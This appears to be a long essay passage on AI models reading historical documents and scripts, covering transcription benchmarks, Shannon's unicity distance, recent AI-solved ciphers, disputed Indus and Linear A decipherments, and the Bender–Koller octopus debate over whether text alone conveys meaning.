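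When Google released Gemini 3 in November, Humphries tried again, as he describes in Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test*. With the original prompt, the released model almost always wrote "14 5", which is the more faithful transcription. With a new prompt to interpret the entries and standardise the units, it gave the correct weight in all 20 trials. That makes a lucky guess unlikely, although every trial used the same page.

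OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse on the same line. It read the price as 1s 3d and worked out a weight of 15¼ pounds from that price and the total. At 15 pence a pound, that weight comes to 228¾ pence, a farthing short of the true total, but both the price and the weight are wrong. Arithmetic can recover one figure from the other two only if the model has read those two correctly.

In another test, Humphries removed the unit prices and column totals from the image and told Gemini that the ledger was in an invented currency, with 15 kales to a quant and 43 quants to a snork. In 9 of 20 trials, the model rejected this claim, using the figures on the page as evidence. One customer had bought 30 gallons of rum for 6/15/0, and another entry listed ¾ of a gallon for 0/3/5. In British money, those come to 54 and about 54.7 pence a gallon, which is the same price, allowing for rounding. In the invented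 currency, they would be 136.5 and 66.7 kales a gallon. A reader who assumed that the merchant charged everyone about the same for rum could therefore reject the prompt's claim using only the figures on the page.

The clearest evidence that arithmetic is not enough comes from a ledger page that Leddy made up. It had six entries in a fictitious currency, each missing a price, a quantity or a total. Humphries gave GPT-5.1 a typed version to rule out errors in reading the page, and it consistently worked out the currency and five of the six missing figures. The sixth was the quantity in a sale of one loaf of sugar, where dividing the total by the unit price gave 10.5. Merchants sold sugar loaves by weight, so the missing quantity was a weight. Both models could do the division, but GPT-5.1 answered either "1 loaf" or "10.5 loaves", while Gemini 3 correctly gave a weight every time.

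Humphries thinks Gemini may be reasoning with something like a model of the historical world. He concedes that it has probably seen many similar ledgers, though not this one, which he photographed himself and the archive had miscatalogued. Either explanation supports the narrower point that reading this line well takes knowledge that is not on the page.

### Medieval German

Models do much worse on material that is further from modern English. *RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, 2026), from a research support unit at the University of Basel, tests language models on 13 kinds of task from historical research. One task, *medieval manuscripts*, uses 12 pages from a fifteenth-century German account of two pilgrimages to Jerusalem, by Hans Rot and his son Peter. As of November 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon shared the best character error rate, 8.8%.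 The median over 118 tests was 29.6%.

These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 1.67%, because they also depend on how well the model separates the main text from marginal notes and the folio number (the number of the leaf). The scoring program calculates a CER for each part and gives each equal weight in the average. If a page has no marginal notes, a model that transcribes 700 characters of main text perfectly but gets a one-digit folio number wrong has an error rate of 50% for that page. The median CER per page was 19% for the main text alone and 37% for the first marginal note.

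The score also measures agreement with one expert's conventions. The expert kept old spellings such as "vnd" for "und" and left abbreviations as the scribes wrote them, so a model loses marks for correctly expanding an abbreviation. That is reasonable for a test of exact transcription, but it means some of the "errors" are correct readings in another style.

The ranking can't reliably separate models with similar scores. The benchmark has only 12 pages, so the margin of error is wide, and its designers treat scores within that margin as tied, which puts 29 models in first place. Some low ranks also don't reflect how well a model reads. RISE reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon came last because it used up its output limit on reasoning before finishing any answer. The images and correct transcriptions have been public since October 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

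### Languages and scripts with few examples

Training on more transcribed pages helps a great deal. For *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 99,491 transcribed pages of historical documents in 46 groups of languages and used most of them to train a small open model further. They scored models by the similarity between the model's text and the correct text, where 100% means identical. On handwritten pages, the extra training raised the small model's average from 42.9% to 70.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested and almost certainly a far larger one, scored 63.6%.

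Scores varied widely around the average. The trained model scored 84.0% on handwritten English but 25.7% on Khmer and 21.5% on Sanskrit. It scored 6.2% on printed Chinese, for which the training set had only six pages.

The extra training also made the model invent less text. In a sample of 50 transcriptions by the original model, 36% contained major invented passages. When it could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, the model wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). It had recognised the type of document and invented the text. Semnani and colleagues found no such passages in the sample after training, although the trained model still made mistakes with proper names, such as "Süss" for "Suso".

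In these tests, unfamiliar languages come with difficult handwriting and damaged pages. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, removed those difficulties. They took sentences in 158 scripts, up to 100 for most of them, and turned them into clean images using computer fonts. They then counted how often 14 models transcribed a sentence with a CER of 5% or less. They sorted the scripts into three tiers according to how common each is on the web. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the best overall score, were:

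| Tier | Scripts | Sentences with a CER of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| High | Latin | 95.3% |
| Middle | Nine, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai | 82.7% |
| Low | The other 148 | 7.7% |

Two smaller models tied with it at 7.7% on the lowest tier, and most of the others scored below 1%. Kargaran and colleagues published these results in April 2026 and tested only two commercial models, neither the strongest available, so stronger ones may do better now. But the drop from the middle tier to the lowest is too steep for bad images to explain. The 148 scripts include Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use.

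The models seldom left the answer blank, except dots.ocr, which returned nothing for 42.1% of its outputs. Averaged over models and scripts, only 12.5% of outputs were in the right script, and 68.4% were in a different one. A model shown Gujarati might answer in Devanagari, the related script used for Hindi, and one shown Coptic might answer in Greek. Other substitutions had less to do with resemblance, such as the Latin letters that models usually gave for Ogham, an early Irish script made of strokes along a line.

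Someone who knows the script can identify the letters in a clean printed sentence with almost no doubt, so the image contains the necessary information. The models lack the correspondence between shapes and characters, much as the network that sorted MNIST into ten groups lacked the groups' names. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which language and script it was looking at and listed every character in the image, sorted by its standard computer code. This help made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts. The list shows which characters are present but not which shape each one matches, and 15 different characters can be matched to 15 shapes in about 1.3 trillion ways.

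The hint did help with Chinese characters, raising the share of accurate sentences by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1 could already recognize those shapes but tended to replace rare characters with common ones, as Gemini did with "Mooss", and the list ruled out the common ones. To read a script it has never learned, a model needs images paired with transcriptions. People who read Khmer or Ethiopic can supply these, but a script that nobody can read requires evidence from another source.

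## Ciphers and undeciphered scripts

A model that never learned Khmer cannot read even a clean page of it, because it cannot match the shapes to characters. Codebreakers start in a similar position, since they can see every symbol of an enciphered message but don't know what any of them stands for, and they have no transcribed examples to learn from. They often succeed anyway because they know what language the message is in.

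### How much text it takes to break a cipher

In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter and uses the same replacement throughout. The list of replacements is the key. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon worked out how much ciphertext is needed to determine the key. His argument depends on how predictable language is. If all 26 letters were equally likely in every position, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it make some letters far more likely than others. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English.

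Suppose a codebreaker has n letters of ciphertext and tries every key. The right key gives English. A wrong key gives something close to a random string, and only a fraction 2^(−3.2n) of random strings make sense as English. The number of wrong keys that give English anyway is therefore about

2^(88 − 3.2n)

For 20 letters, that is 2²⁴, or about 17 million keys. For 40 letters it is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the chance that even one wrong key works is about one in a trillion. The crossover comes when the redundancy of the text has used up the 88 bits of the key:

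n = H(K) / D = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per letter. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. It is an average, and many of the 17 million keys differ only in letters that the message never uses. But it agrees with experience. Shannon noted that a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while one of 20 letters usually has several.

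The formula shows when only one answer is left, but not how to find it, and nobody tries all 10²⁶ keys. The traditional method is to match the most frequent symbols with the most frequent letters. Careful writers made this difficult by using several symbols for the same letter. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War in which Von Wandersleben used up to eight different symbols for E. Breaking it took software, trial and error, and a researcher who knew old German. Extra symbols also make the key longer, which raises the unicity distance.

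If the key grows as fast as the message, the unicity distance is infinite. In a one-time pad, the key is a random list of shifts, one for each letter, that the sender uses only once. Each new letter of ciphertext adds 3.2 bits of redundancy but also 4.7 bits of key, so a codebreaker never has enough redundancy to determine the key. Any four letters of ciphertext decrypt to ANNA under one key and RUTH under another, and both keys are equally likely, so an interceptor learns only the length of the message.

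The pad resembles the coin game, while a substitution cipher is more like the day-night game, since one key decodes every message written with it. But the letters of English can't be interchanged the way day and night could. Swapping E and Z throughout a page of English turns it into nonsense, so anyone who knows English can work out which letter each symbol stands for without having seen a labelled letter.

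### Learning to read by spelling

The same reasoning lets a program learn to read without transcriptions. In *Learning to Read by Spelling*, Gupta, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2018) trained a network on images of printed lines and on typed English text, without pairing the text with the images. They divided the problem into sorting the shapes into classes and finding which letter each class represents, and they point out that the second part amounts to solving a substitution cipher.

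They trained two networks against each other. The recogniser turns an image into a string of characters. The discriminator receives strings without images, some real English and some from the recogniser, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Training then adjusts the recogniser so that the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. By the end, the recogniser's output has the letter frequencies, common letter combinations and words of real text.

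A recogniser could produce fluent English unrelated to the image, much as some models did on the illegible patches of the Uruguayan microfilm. Gupta and colleagues prevented this mainly by basing each output character on a strip of the image only about two and a half characters wide, while the discriminator receives 21 characters at a time. Because each strip is so narrow, the recogniser can produce whole words and phrases only if its output follows the image.

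The network first learned the space, which divided the line into words. Short common words such as "to" and "it" came next, and rare letters such as "v" and "w" came late. In a separate experiment with seven-letter words, the order in which the network learned letters correlated strongly (0.80) with their frequency in English. E, s, i and a nearly always came early, and z, x, j and q last. The exception was g, which the network sometimes learned before any other letter. About 8.5% of the training words ended in "-ing", so g appeared repeatedly in the last position.

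On computer-generated images, the finished network got about 99% of characters and 95% of words right. Gupta and colleagues then tried scanned pages from a historical book on gout by James Parkinson, where uneven spacing makes it hard to tell where each letter ends. A modified network read 96.2% of characters and 84.8% of words correctly on lines it had not trained on. The typed text came from other pages of the same book, which must have helped with the medical vocabulary. But the typed text does not have to match the text in the images closely. With generated images of news text, replacing typed news with *War and Peace* lowered word accuracy only from 95.3% to 92.5%.

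Longer words were easier to learn from. The table gives three of the lengths they tried. Redundancy is calculated from their word counts, as the bits in a random string of that length minus the bits needed to pick one English word.

| Letters per word | English words of that length | Redundancy per word | Did the network learn to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 7,000 | 11 bits | No |
| 7 | about 13,000 | 19 bits | Yes, but slowly |
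| 13 | about 2,500 | 50 bits | Yes, fastest of all |

By Shannon's formula, about nine different five-letter words should be enough to determine the alphabet. The network had 100,000 images of such words, so the data contained the answer, but this training method did not recover it.

The method needs plenty of typed text in the right language. It also needs running text, so it could not have named the ten groups of MNIST digits.

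### The historical ciphers of 2026

In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) similarly split the work when they gave enciphered postcards to OpenAI's GPT models. The models first transcribed the symbols and then deciphered the transcription. Most such postcards use simple substitution, and GPT solved several typical ones.

Later in the year, newer models solved much harder ciphers. The best-known is an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, a French general stationed on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter, and had a solution six hours later. According to 凤凰网's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), the image was poor because the only complete public image was a scan from a 1969 French journal. The model transcribed the letter, analysed the cipher, wrote its own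 programs and compared the result with historical sources. Church published the transcription, the key and a program that reproduces the decipherment.

Antipov (2026), in *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо*, reports that the cipher has 155 signs and that the model recovered most of the key. A key that assigns one of 26 letters to each of 155 signs has about 730 bits. At 3.2 bits per letter, about 230 letters of text are needed to determine it. This estimate is rough because military ciphers of the period also had signs for syllables and whole words, but the enciphered letter is two dozen lines long, so it was probably long enough.

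Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would give coherent and historically consistent text. The point about coherence is Shannon's argument, and the historical consistency is an independent check. On March 16, 1809, Napoleon had ordered Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, to tell Marmont in cipher where the main French and allied forces were. The deciphered letter gives troop positions, and its numbers and the ranks of its generals fit late March 1809. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers on the website Cryptiana, checked the solution and corrected the letter's date on the list from 1807 to 1809.

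Two ciphers by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart show how much keys can differ. The shorter one, printed at the end of a book of 1653, consists of two lines of 32 numbers each. People had tried frequency analysis and substitution on it without success. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found the answer in 44 minutes. The key is a list of 32 numbered petitions. Each number in a line gives the position of a word in the corresponding petition, and the initial letter of that word is the decoded letter. The result is a rhyming couplet. The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second, which ends in "land", asks God to put the king in power over the whole country.

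Frequency analysis could not have worked, because the number 3 stands for G, R, E, O and A in the first line alone. But once a solver has guessed the rule, there are almost no choices left to make. Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy, far more than the number of bits needed to state the rule, so the rhyme is very unlikely to be an accident.

The longer cipher, with 285 numbers, works the same way with the pages of another of Urquhart's books. In 231 of the 275 positions that can be checked, the number corresponds to the first word on the page that begins with the required letter. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a false decipherment. Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, which the model tried and failed to explain. That failure counts in the solution's favour, since a rule loose enough to turn anything into English would have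 produced English here too.

Some commenters on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) doubted that the short cipher is in the original 1653 printing. Jaff used an 1834 edition. If they are right, the rhyme would have a different author, but the decoding would still not be a coincidence.

By mid-October, AI had solved most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, nearly all of them within a month. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Tomokiyo expects some to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. An older entry on the list was a single enciphered paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) says that the paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding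 another of Danzay's letters, from 1578, with the decipherment written in the margin.

That margin is the most direct kind of anchor, a set of labels for the signs. For Church and Jaff, the anchor was the language. The letter to Marmont is in French and Urquhart's verses are in English, so a solver could recognise a right answer.

### What an unread script gives away

If scholars don't know the language of an ancient script, they have no way to recognise a correct decipherment. They can still learn a good deal about the script's form.

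The number of different signs in a script suggests what kind of script it is. Alphabets usually have 20 to 40 signs, and scripts with a sign for each syllable mostly have between 50 and a few hundred. Scripts with a sign for each word need hundreds or thousands. The count depends on judging whether two similar shapes are different signs or one sign written by two people. Estimates for the Indus script, from the Bronze Age cities of what is now Pakistan and northwest India, range from about 400 signs to about 700.

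Word boundaries leave statistical traces even in text without spaces. Within a word, the preceding signs narrow down what comes next. At the end of a word, many more signs can follow, so the conditional entropy of the next sign rises. A program can mark the places where it rises most as likely word boundaries.

The direction of writing often shows in the layout, when a carver ran out of room and squeezed the last signs together. Sign statistics can also reveal it. Ashraf and Sinha, in *The "Handedness" of Language* (2018), found that words in many languages begin with a wider variety of signs than they end with. In the Indus inscriptions, this difference indicates writing from right to left, which agrees with the archaeological evidence.

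In 2009, the computer scientist Rajesh Rao and colleagues built a statistical model of which Indus signs tend to follow which, and used it to suggest the missing signs on damaged objects. Like the learner in the day-night game, the model has no information about what any sign means.

Linear B, which the Mycenaean Greeks used on Crete and the mainland, is the standard example of a script that scholars deciphered without a bilingual text. Statistical work contributed a lot to the decipherment. Alice Kober found sets of words with the same beginning and different endings, as in a language with grammatical cases. In a syllabic script for English, "Ca-na-da" and "Ca-na-di-an" would share their first two signs and then differ. Someone who knew neither the sounds nor the language could still guess that the signs for *da* and *di* begin with the same consonant. Michael Ventris collected such guesses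 in a grid, with a row for each unknown consonant and a column for each unknown vowel.

The grid contained no sounds, and more counting could not have supplied any. Ventris got the first sounds from outside the grid. A few signs looked like signs in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. Some words found only on Cretan tablets looked like place names, so Ventris tried the names of Cretan towns known from Greek literature, such as Knossos and its harbour, Amnisos. Each sound that fitted helped identify the sounds of other signs in the same row and column. In 1952 the resulting words turned out to be Greek, although Ventris had long expected the language to be related to Etruscan.

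The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen tested Ventris's values on a tablet that had played no part in the decipherment. The tablet had drawings of vessels beside the words. The word next to the tripods read *ti-ri-po-de*, and the words next to the jars described them as having four handles, three or none, which matched the drawings. The drawings linked the words to objects and provided a check that the readings could have failed.

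### The Indus claim

The Indus script offers much less to work with. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), a typical inscription has about five signs, there is no bilingual text, and nobody knows which language the Indus people spoke. Many scholars think it was an early relative of Tamil, in the Dravidian family, while others think it was related to Sanskrit. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued in 2004 that the signs are not writing and work more like coats of arms. *Mahadevan's Indus Script Dictionary*, an introduction to one scholar's proposals, notes that none of the many decipherments since the 1920s has won wide acceptance.

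On November 24, 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. They had worked with Anthropic's Claude. When Raj first asked it to decipher the script, it answered that this was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one and asked how.

Their paper assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. From there, as National Geographic describes it, the method has four steps:

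- Find the pattern in the order of the signs. The paper divides each seal into an opener, a middle, a count and a closer.
- Decide what each sign depicts, such as a fish.
- Translate that word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda (a family of languages in eastern and central India).
- See in which language the results best match known proper names.

As a control, the researchers scrambled the signs on the seals and repeated the test for each language. Tamil fitted best, and the paper gives meanings for 150 signs, which account for 86% of the legible signs on the seals.

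The resemblance to Linear B is loose. Kober could compare endings because signs for syllables share consonants and vowels, so finding the sound of one sign gives clues to the sounds of others. If each sign is a whole word, learning that one means "fish" doesn't help with the next, and each of the 150 meanings has to be guessed separately.

### Swapping the language

Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that the method might favor names that are easy to draw. To test this, he ran Japanese through the same code, which produced a Japanese reading of the same seal. He concluded that nobody had deciphered the script.

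Nobody thinks the Indus people spoke Japanese, so swapping in Japanese shows how easily the method produces wrong readings. A successful reading is evidence only to the extent that wrong guesses would have failed. If a method yields readings for 65% of seals in Tamil and 60% in Japanese, most of the success comes from the method. If the Japanese figure were only 5%, the Tamil result would need another explanation.

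Shannon's reasoning gives a sense of the scale. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a decipherer has ten plausible words to choose from for each of 150 signs. The key then has 150 × log₂ 10 ≈ 500 bits. How many inscriptions it takes to settle the key depends on p, the probability that a wrong set of choices still gives an acceptable reading of one inscription. Each inscription contributes −log₂ p bits:

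- If p is 1%, an inscription contributes 6.6 bits, and about 75 inscriptions are enough.
- If p is 95%, it contributes 0.07 bits, and the decipherer needs about 6,700 inscriptions. Only about 4,000 are known.

Short inscriptions raise p, because five signs are easy to make sense of. A long list of possible names, freedom to choose what a drawing shows, and loose spelling matches also raise it. Researchers can estimate p by repeating the decipherment with a language that is certainly wrong. In the letter to Marmont, by contrast, a wrong key almost never produces French, because each sign must keep its value through two dozen lines.

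Raj's scrambled seals test whether the order of the signs is random, and everyone already agreed that it is not. A method that expects an opener at one end and a closer at the other may well do better on real seals than on scrambled ones, whichever language it uses to fill the slots.

Comparing Tamil with Sanskrit and Munda comes closer, because it is a kind of swap, and Tamil won. But, as Garlapati worried, a language could win because its names more often refer to things that are easy to draw. The comparison is also harder to trust because *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (yajnadevam, 2024) reads the inscriptions as grammatical Sanskrit. That paper calls all earlier attempts unfalsifiable and treats the script as a cryptogram of the kind Shannon described. It reduces most of the signs to variants of 76 basic ones and the rest to combinations. But Shannon's formula assumes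 that the codebreaker knows the language and the type of cipher. Every decision to merge two signs or adjust the grammar must also be counted in H(K). The Tamil and Sanskrit readings cannot both be right, so at least one of the methods has misread a great many seals.

Garlapati's test shows that the code can generate false readings, but one seal read in Japanese does not establish that Japanese works as well as Tamil across all the seals. A full comparison would use name lists of equal size, decide what each sign depicts before anyone looks at the names, and report the share of inscriptions read in each language. Even a method that fails the test could have found the right language by luck. Rao, who has worked on the script since 2009, told National Geographic that people should not dismiss new methods out of hand but that the work needs rigour and peer review.

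### Linear A

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, is an intermediate case. The two scripts share about 60 syllabic signs, so scholars can roughly sound out much of Linear A by borrowing the sound values from Linear B, but they have not identified the language it records.

In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have identified the language of Linear A as an extinct Semitic language related to Hebrew. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of Di Mino, describes the key step. A prayer formula recurs at five sanctuaries on Crete, and its first word contains a sign, numbered 301, that has no counterpart in Linear B. Di Mino read the sign as *na*, which gives the root n-w-y, "to dwell", known from Hebrew and Akkadian. From there he proposed sounds for 40 signs, 13 of them previously unknown,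 and English meanings for 408 words. He used Claude to write programs that searched the digitised inscriptions and tested hypotheses on them.

In the same line of the prayer, a sign that scholars read as *na* appears twice in one word, so Di Mino's reading gives the syllable two signs. Some scripts do have two signs for one syllable, but each such pair is another choice the decipherer makes to fit the text. Chance matches with Semitic roots are also easy to find, because three consonants are enough for a match and a decipherer can search the dictionaries of several related languages. Cyrus Gordon's 1957 Semitic reading never gained wide acceptance.

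Running the same search with the roots of an unrelated language would show how many of the 408 words to expect by chance. Di Mino also says the work settles the sounds of five Linear B signs that were still unknown. That part is easier to check, since Linear B records Greek and the new sounds must produce Greek words. When AI Clambake reported the proposed decipherment, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing it, and the nine-page draft had not yet been submitted to a journal.

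### Translation without parallel texts

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2023), Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber and colleagues consider whether statistics could ever be enough to translate an unknown language with no bilingual text and no known relatives. Their motivating case is the clicks of sperm whales, for which a bilingual text is unlikely to be found.

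They assume a fixed set of candidate translators, which can be very large but must include the right one. Each candidate turns every message in the unknown language into a sentence of a known one. They also assume a way of judging how plausible a sentence is without any evidence about the translation, such as the probability a language model assigns it. The procedure is to run all the messages through each candidate and keep the one whose output is most plausible overall.

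In the simpler of their two models, every sentence either makes sense or is nonsense. Correct translations always make sense, and a wrong translation is nonsense with probability α, independently of the others. Consider a candidate that mistranslates a fraction ε of messages. The chance that it gets through m different messages without producing any nonsense is about

(1 − αε)^m ≤ e^(−αεm)

With N candidates, the expected number of such bad translators that survive is at most N times that. It becomes small once ε is larger than about

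ln N / (αm)

so any candidate that survives is very likely to have an error rate no higher than this. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues prove a bound of this form. The structure is the same as Shannon's: ln N measures the size of the key, and α plays the part of redundancy. If α were 1, every mistranslation would give itself away, as it would if the learner had the correct translations to compare. Doing without parallel texts therefore costs a factor of about 1/α in the amount of text, which is modest unless mistranslations usually make sense.

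The number m counts different messages, because hearing the same one again adds no new test. An animal with only a dozen distinct calls might therefore remain untranslatable however long anyone listened, while a richer system of communication would be easier to translate. In their second model, messages state relations between things, and the learner must match the words of one language to those of the other. Errors also become rarer in this model as the language becomes more complex and as the two sets of speakers have more in common to talk about. Experiments on artificial data agreed with the bounds.

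The theorems cover how much data is needed, but not how long it would take to search the candidates. They also assume that wrong translations turn into nonsense at random. In the day-night game, swapping the two meanings gives a sequence that makes perfect sense, so α for that mistake is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. A real language could contain such pairs. With whales, a further difficulty is that people judge which translations are plausible. If whales mostly discuss things that people find strange, the correct translation might look like nonsense, and the procedure would reject it in favour of one that sounds more human.

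## The octopus test: whether text alone can teach meaning

A codebreaker who cannot identify the language of a text still knows another language and a good deal about the world the writers lived in. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagined a learner with neither advantage. They concluded that a language model, a program that learns to predict words from the surrounding text, cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text there is.

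### Two islands and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a telegraph cable on the sea floor. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen either island. After listening for a long time, it can predict quite accurately how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A's messages, posing as B.

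The octopus can probably keep this up as long as A wants small talk, because a chatty reply only has to fit the conversation. The task gets harder when A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may have noticed that those words appear in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about nails with "Cool idea, great job!" That reply may satisfy A, but only because she assumes that anyone who writes English sentences means something by them. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to send, and that A would see through the deception if she survived.

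Readers have argued a good deal about which messages the octopus could answer. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, quotes Bender's response that this was not really the point, which was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". (O is the octopus, and an LM is a language model.)

### The argument

The argument behind the story has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
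- A language model's training data contain only form.
- Form does not determine the relation.

If all three are true, no amount of training on text can teach a model what the text means.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent* that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. The intent is about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, a bank account or an imaginary world. An expression also has a *conventional meaning*, which stays the same whenever people use it and helps a listener get from the expression to the intent. If someone says that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon", the conventional meaning only identifies the emperor. The listener has to work out from the situation that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside the coat.

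The premise about training data applies only to programs that learn by predicting text. Bender and Koller exempt programs that also learn from other data, such as reading-comprehension questions with answers, because the answers add information about how pieces of text relate in meaning.

Bender and Koller support the premise that form does not determine meaning mostly with examples, including Harnad's Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary and one about programming languages. They also imagine a model that trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and their point is that the training makes it so. The model may have learned that "dog" behaves much like "cat" in sentences, and that certain furry shapes recur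 in photographs, but nothing in its training connected the word to the shape. The correspondence between them is left open, as it was between the ten groups of digits and their names.

They also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings suggest that children need other people to learn a language, but are weaker evidence about what form contains, because the children did not learn even from television, which pairs speech with pictures.

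Bender and Koller argue that even an enormous amount of text would not be enough, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This argument rules out a learner that only memorises, but a language model might also generalise, as a network does when it correctly reads a digit it has never seen.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

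In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning depends on a link to something outside language. Many expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion", mean something to people although they refer to nothing. Even for ordinary objects, they argue, reference is not what matters most. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or keep track of them entirely online. People would still call them stamps because they would buy them to have letters delivered.

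Something is a stamp, then, because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call a concept's relations to other concepts its *conceptual role*. The equation F = ma similarly relates force, mass and acceleration to one another. Most people who learn it at school could not explain what a force or a mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it are still meaningful.

Text carries evidence of these relations because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. The octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, but people once did not know that water is H₂O, and "water" still meant something to them.

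Their account suggests instead that the octopus could help with the bear attack without being able to recognise a bear. To send back useful advice, such as tying a sharp stone to the longest stick, it would need to know how bears, sticks, stones and injuries are related. Text could contain all of this, although two islanders chatting about their day might never mention it.

Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a model can learn from text which words are similar and how the parts of a sentence depend on one another, but they do not call that meaning. To some extent, the two pairs of researchers use "meaning" for different things. They also disagree on substance, because Piantadosi and Hill also hold that the right relationships between concepts let a person determine what a word refers to. That works only if no other assignment of words to things fits the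 relationships equally well. In the day-night game, a learner could learn everything about how the circle and the square relate to each other and still not know which one meant "day".

Critics often add that language models have no intentions of their own. Piantadosi and Hill answer that a model's words come from internal states that have conceptual roles, and they think large models probably plan ahead to some degree. But a model without intentions could still work out what a writer intended, which is what Bender and Koller's definition of understanding requires.

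### Words that come with a history

Some philosophers doubt that a language model receives only form, because they think a word refers to things through its history. On this view, a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person, whatever the latest speaker knows. A student who has only heard the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still refer to him. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this idea famous. It is a form of *externalism*, the position that reference depends on things outside the speaker's mind.

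Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in 2024. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) explains their argument that a model's inputs are more than bare strings because people have long used those strings to refer to things. It also describes a stronger version by Koch, in which names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data.

Suppose a stranger copies "Anna arrives on Tuesday" from the letter about Anna without knowing the family. In the copy, "Anna" still refers to the niece, if the writer meant her, but the stranger doesn't know which Anna that is. Similarly, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not pick one out. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore be right about reference while Bender and Koller are right about understanding, which Bender and Koller define as getting from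 the words to what the speaker meant.

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy responded to Mandelkern and Linzen in June 2026 with an internalist rejoinder. Internalists hold that what a word refers to depends on the mind of the person using it. If they are right, a chain of earlier uses is not enough to make a model's words refer to things, and whether they do depends on the model's internal states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine elements of both positions. According to Rhee, they set two conditions for a model's internal states to be about things in the world. The states must carry information about those things, and some process of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but unlike rain gauges, which people make to measure rain, they do not have that function. On this account, a model does not need eyes or hands, because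 information about the world can reach it through text, but relations among words are not enough.

The condition about selection is the harder one to meet for a model trained only to predict text. Training strengthens whatever improves the predictions, whether or not it matches the world. If people check and rate a model's answers, training on those ratings could select more directly for accuracy about the world.

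Rhee accepts the externalist point but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A historical chain may explain why "Paris" in a model's output is about Paris, but not how the model brings up the right facts in context and distinguishes the French capital from Paris, Texas.

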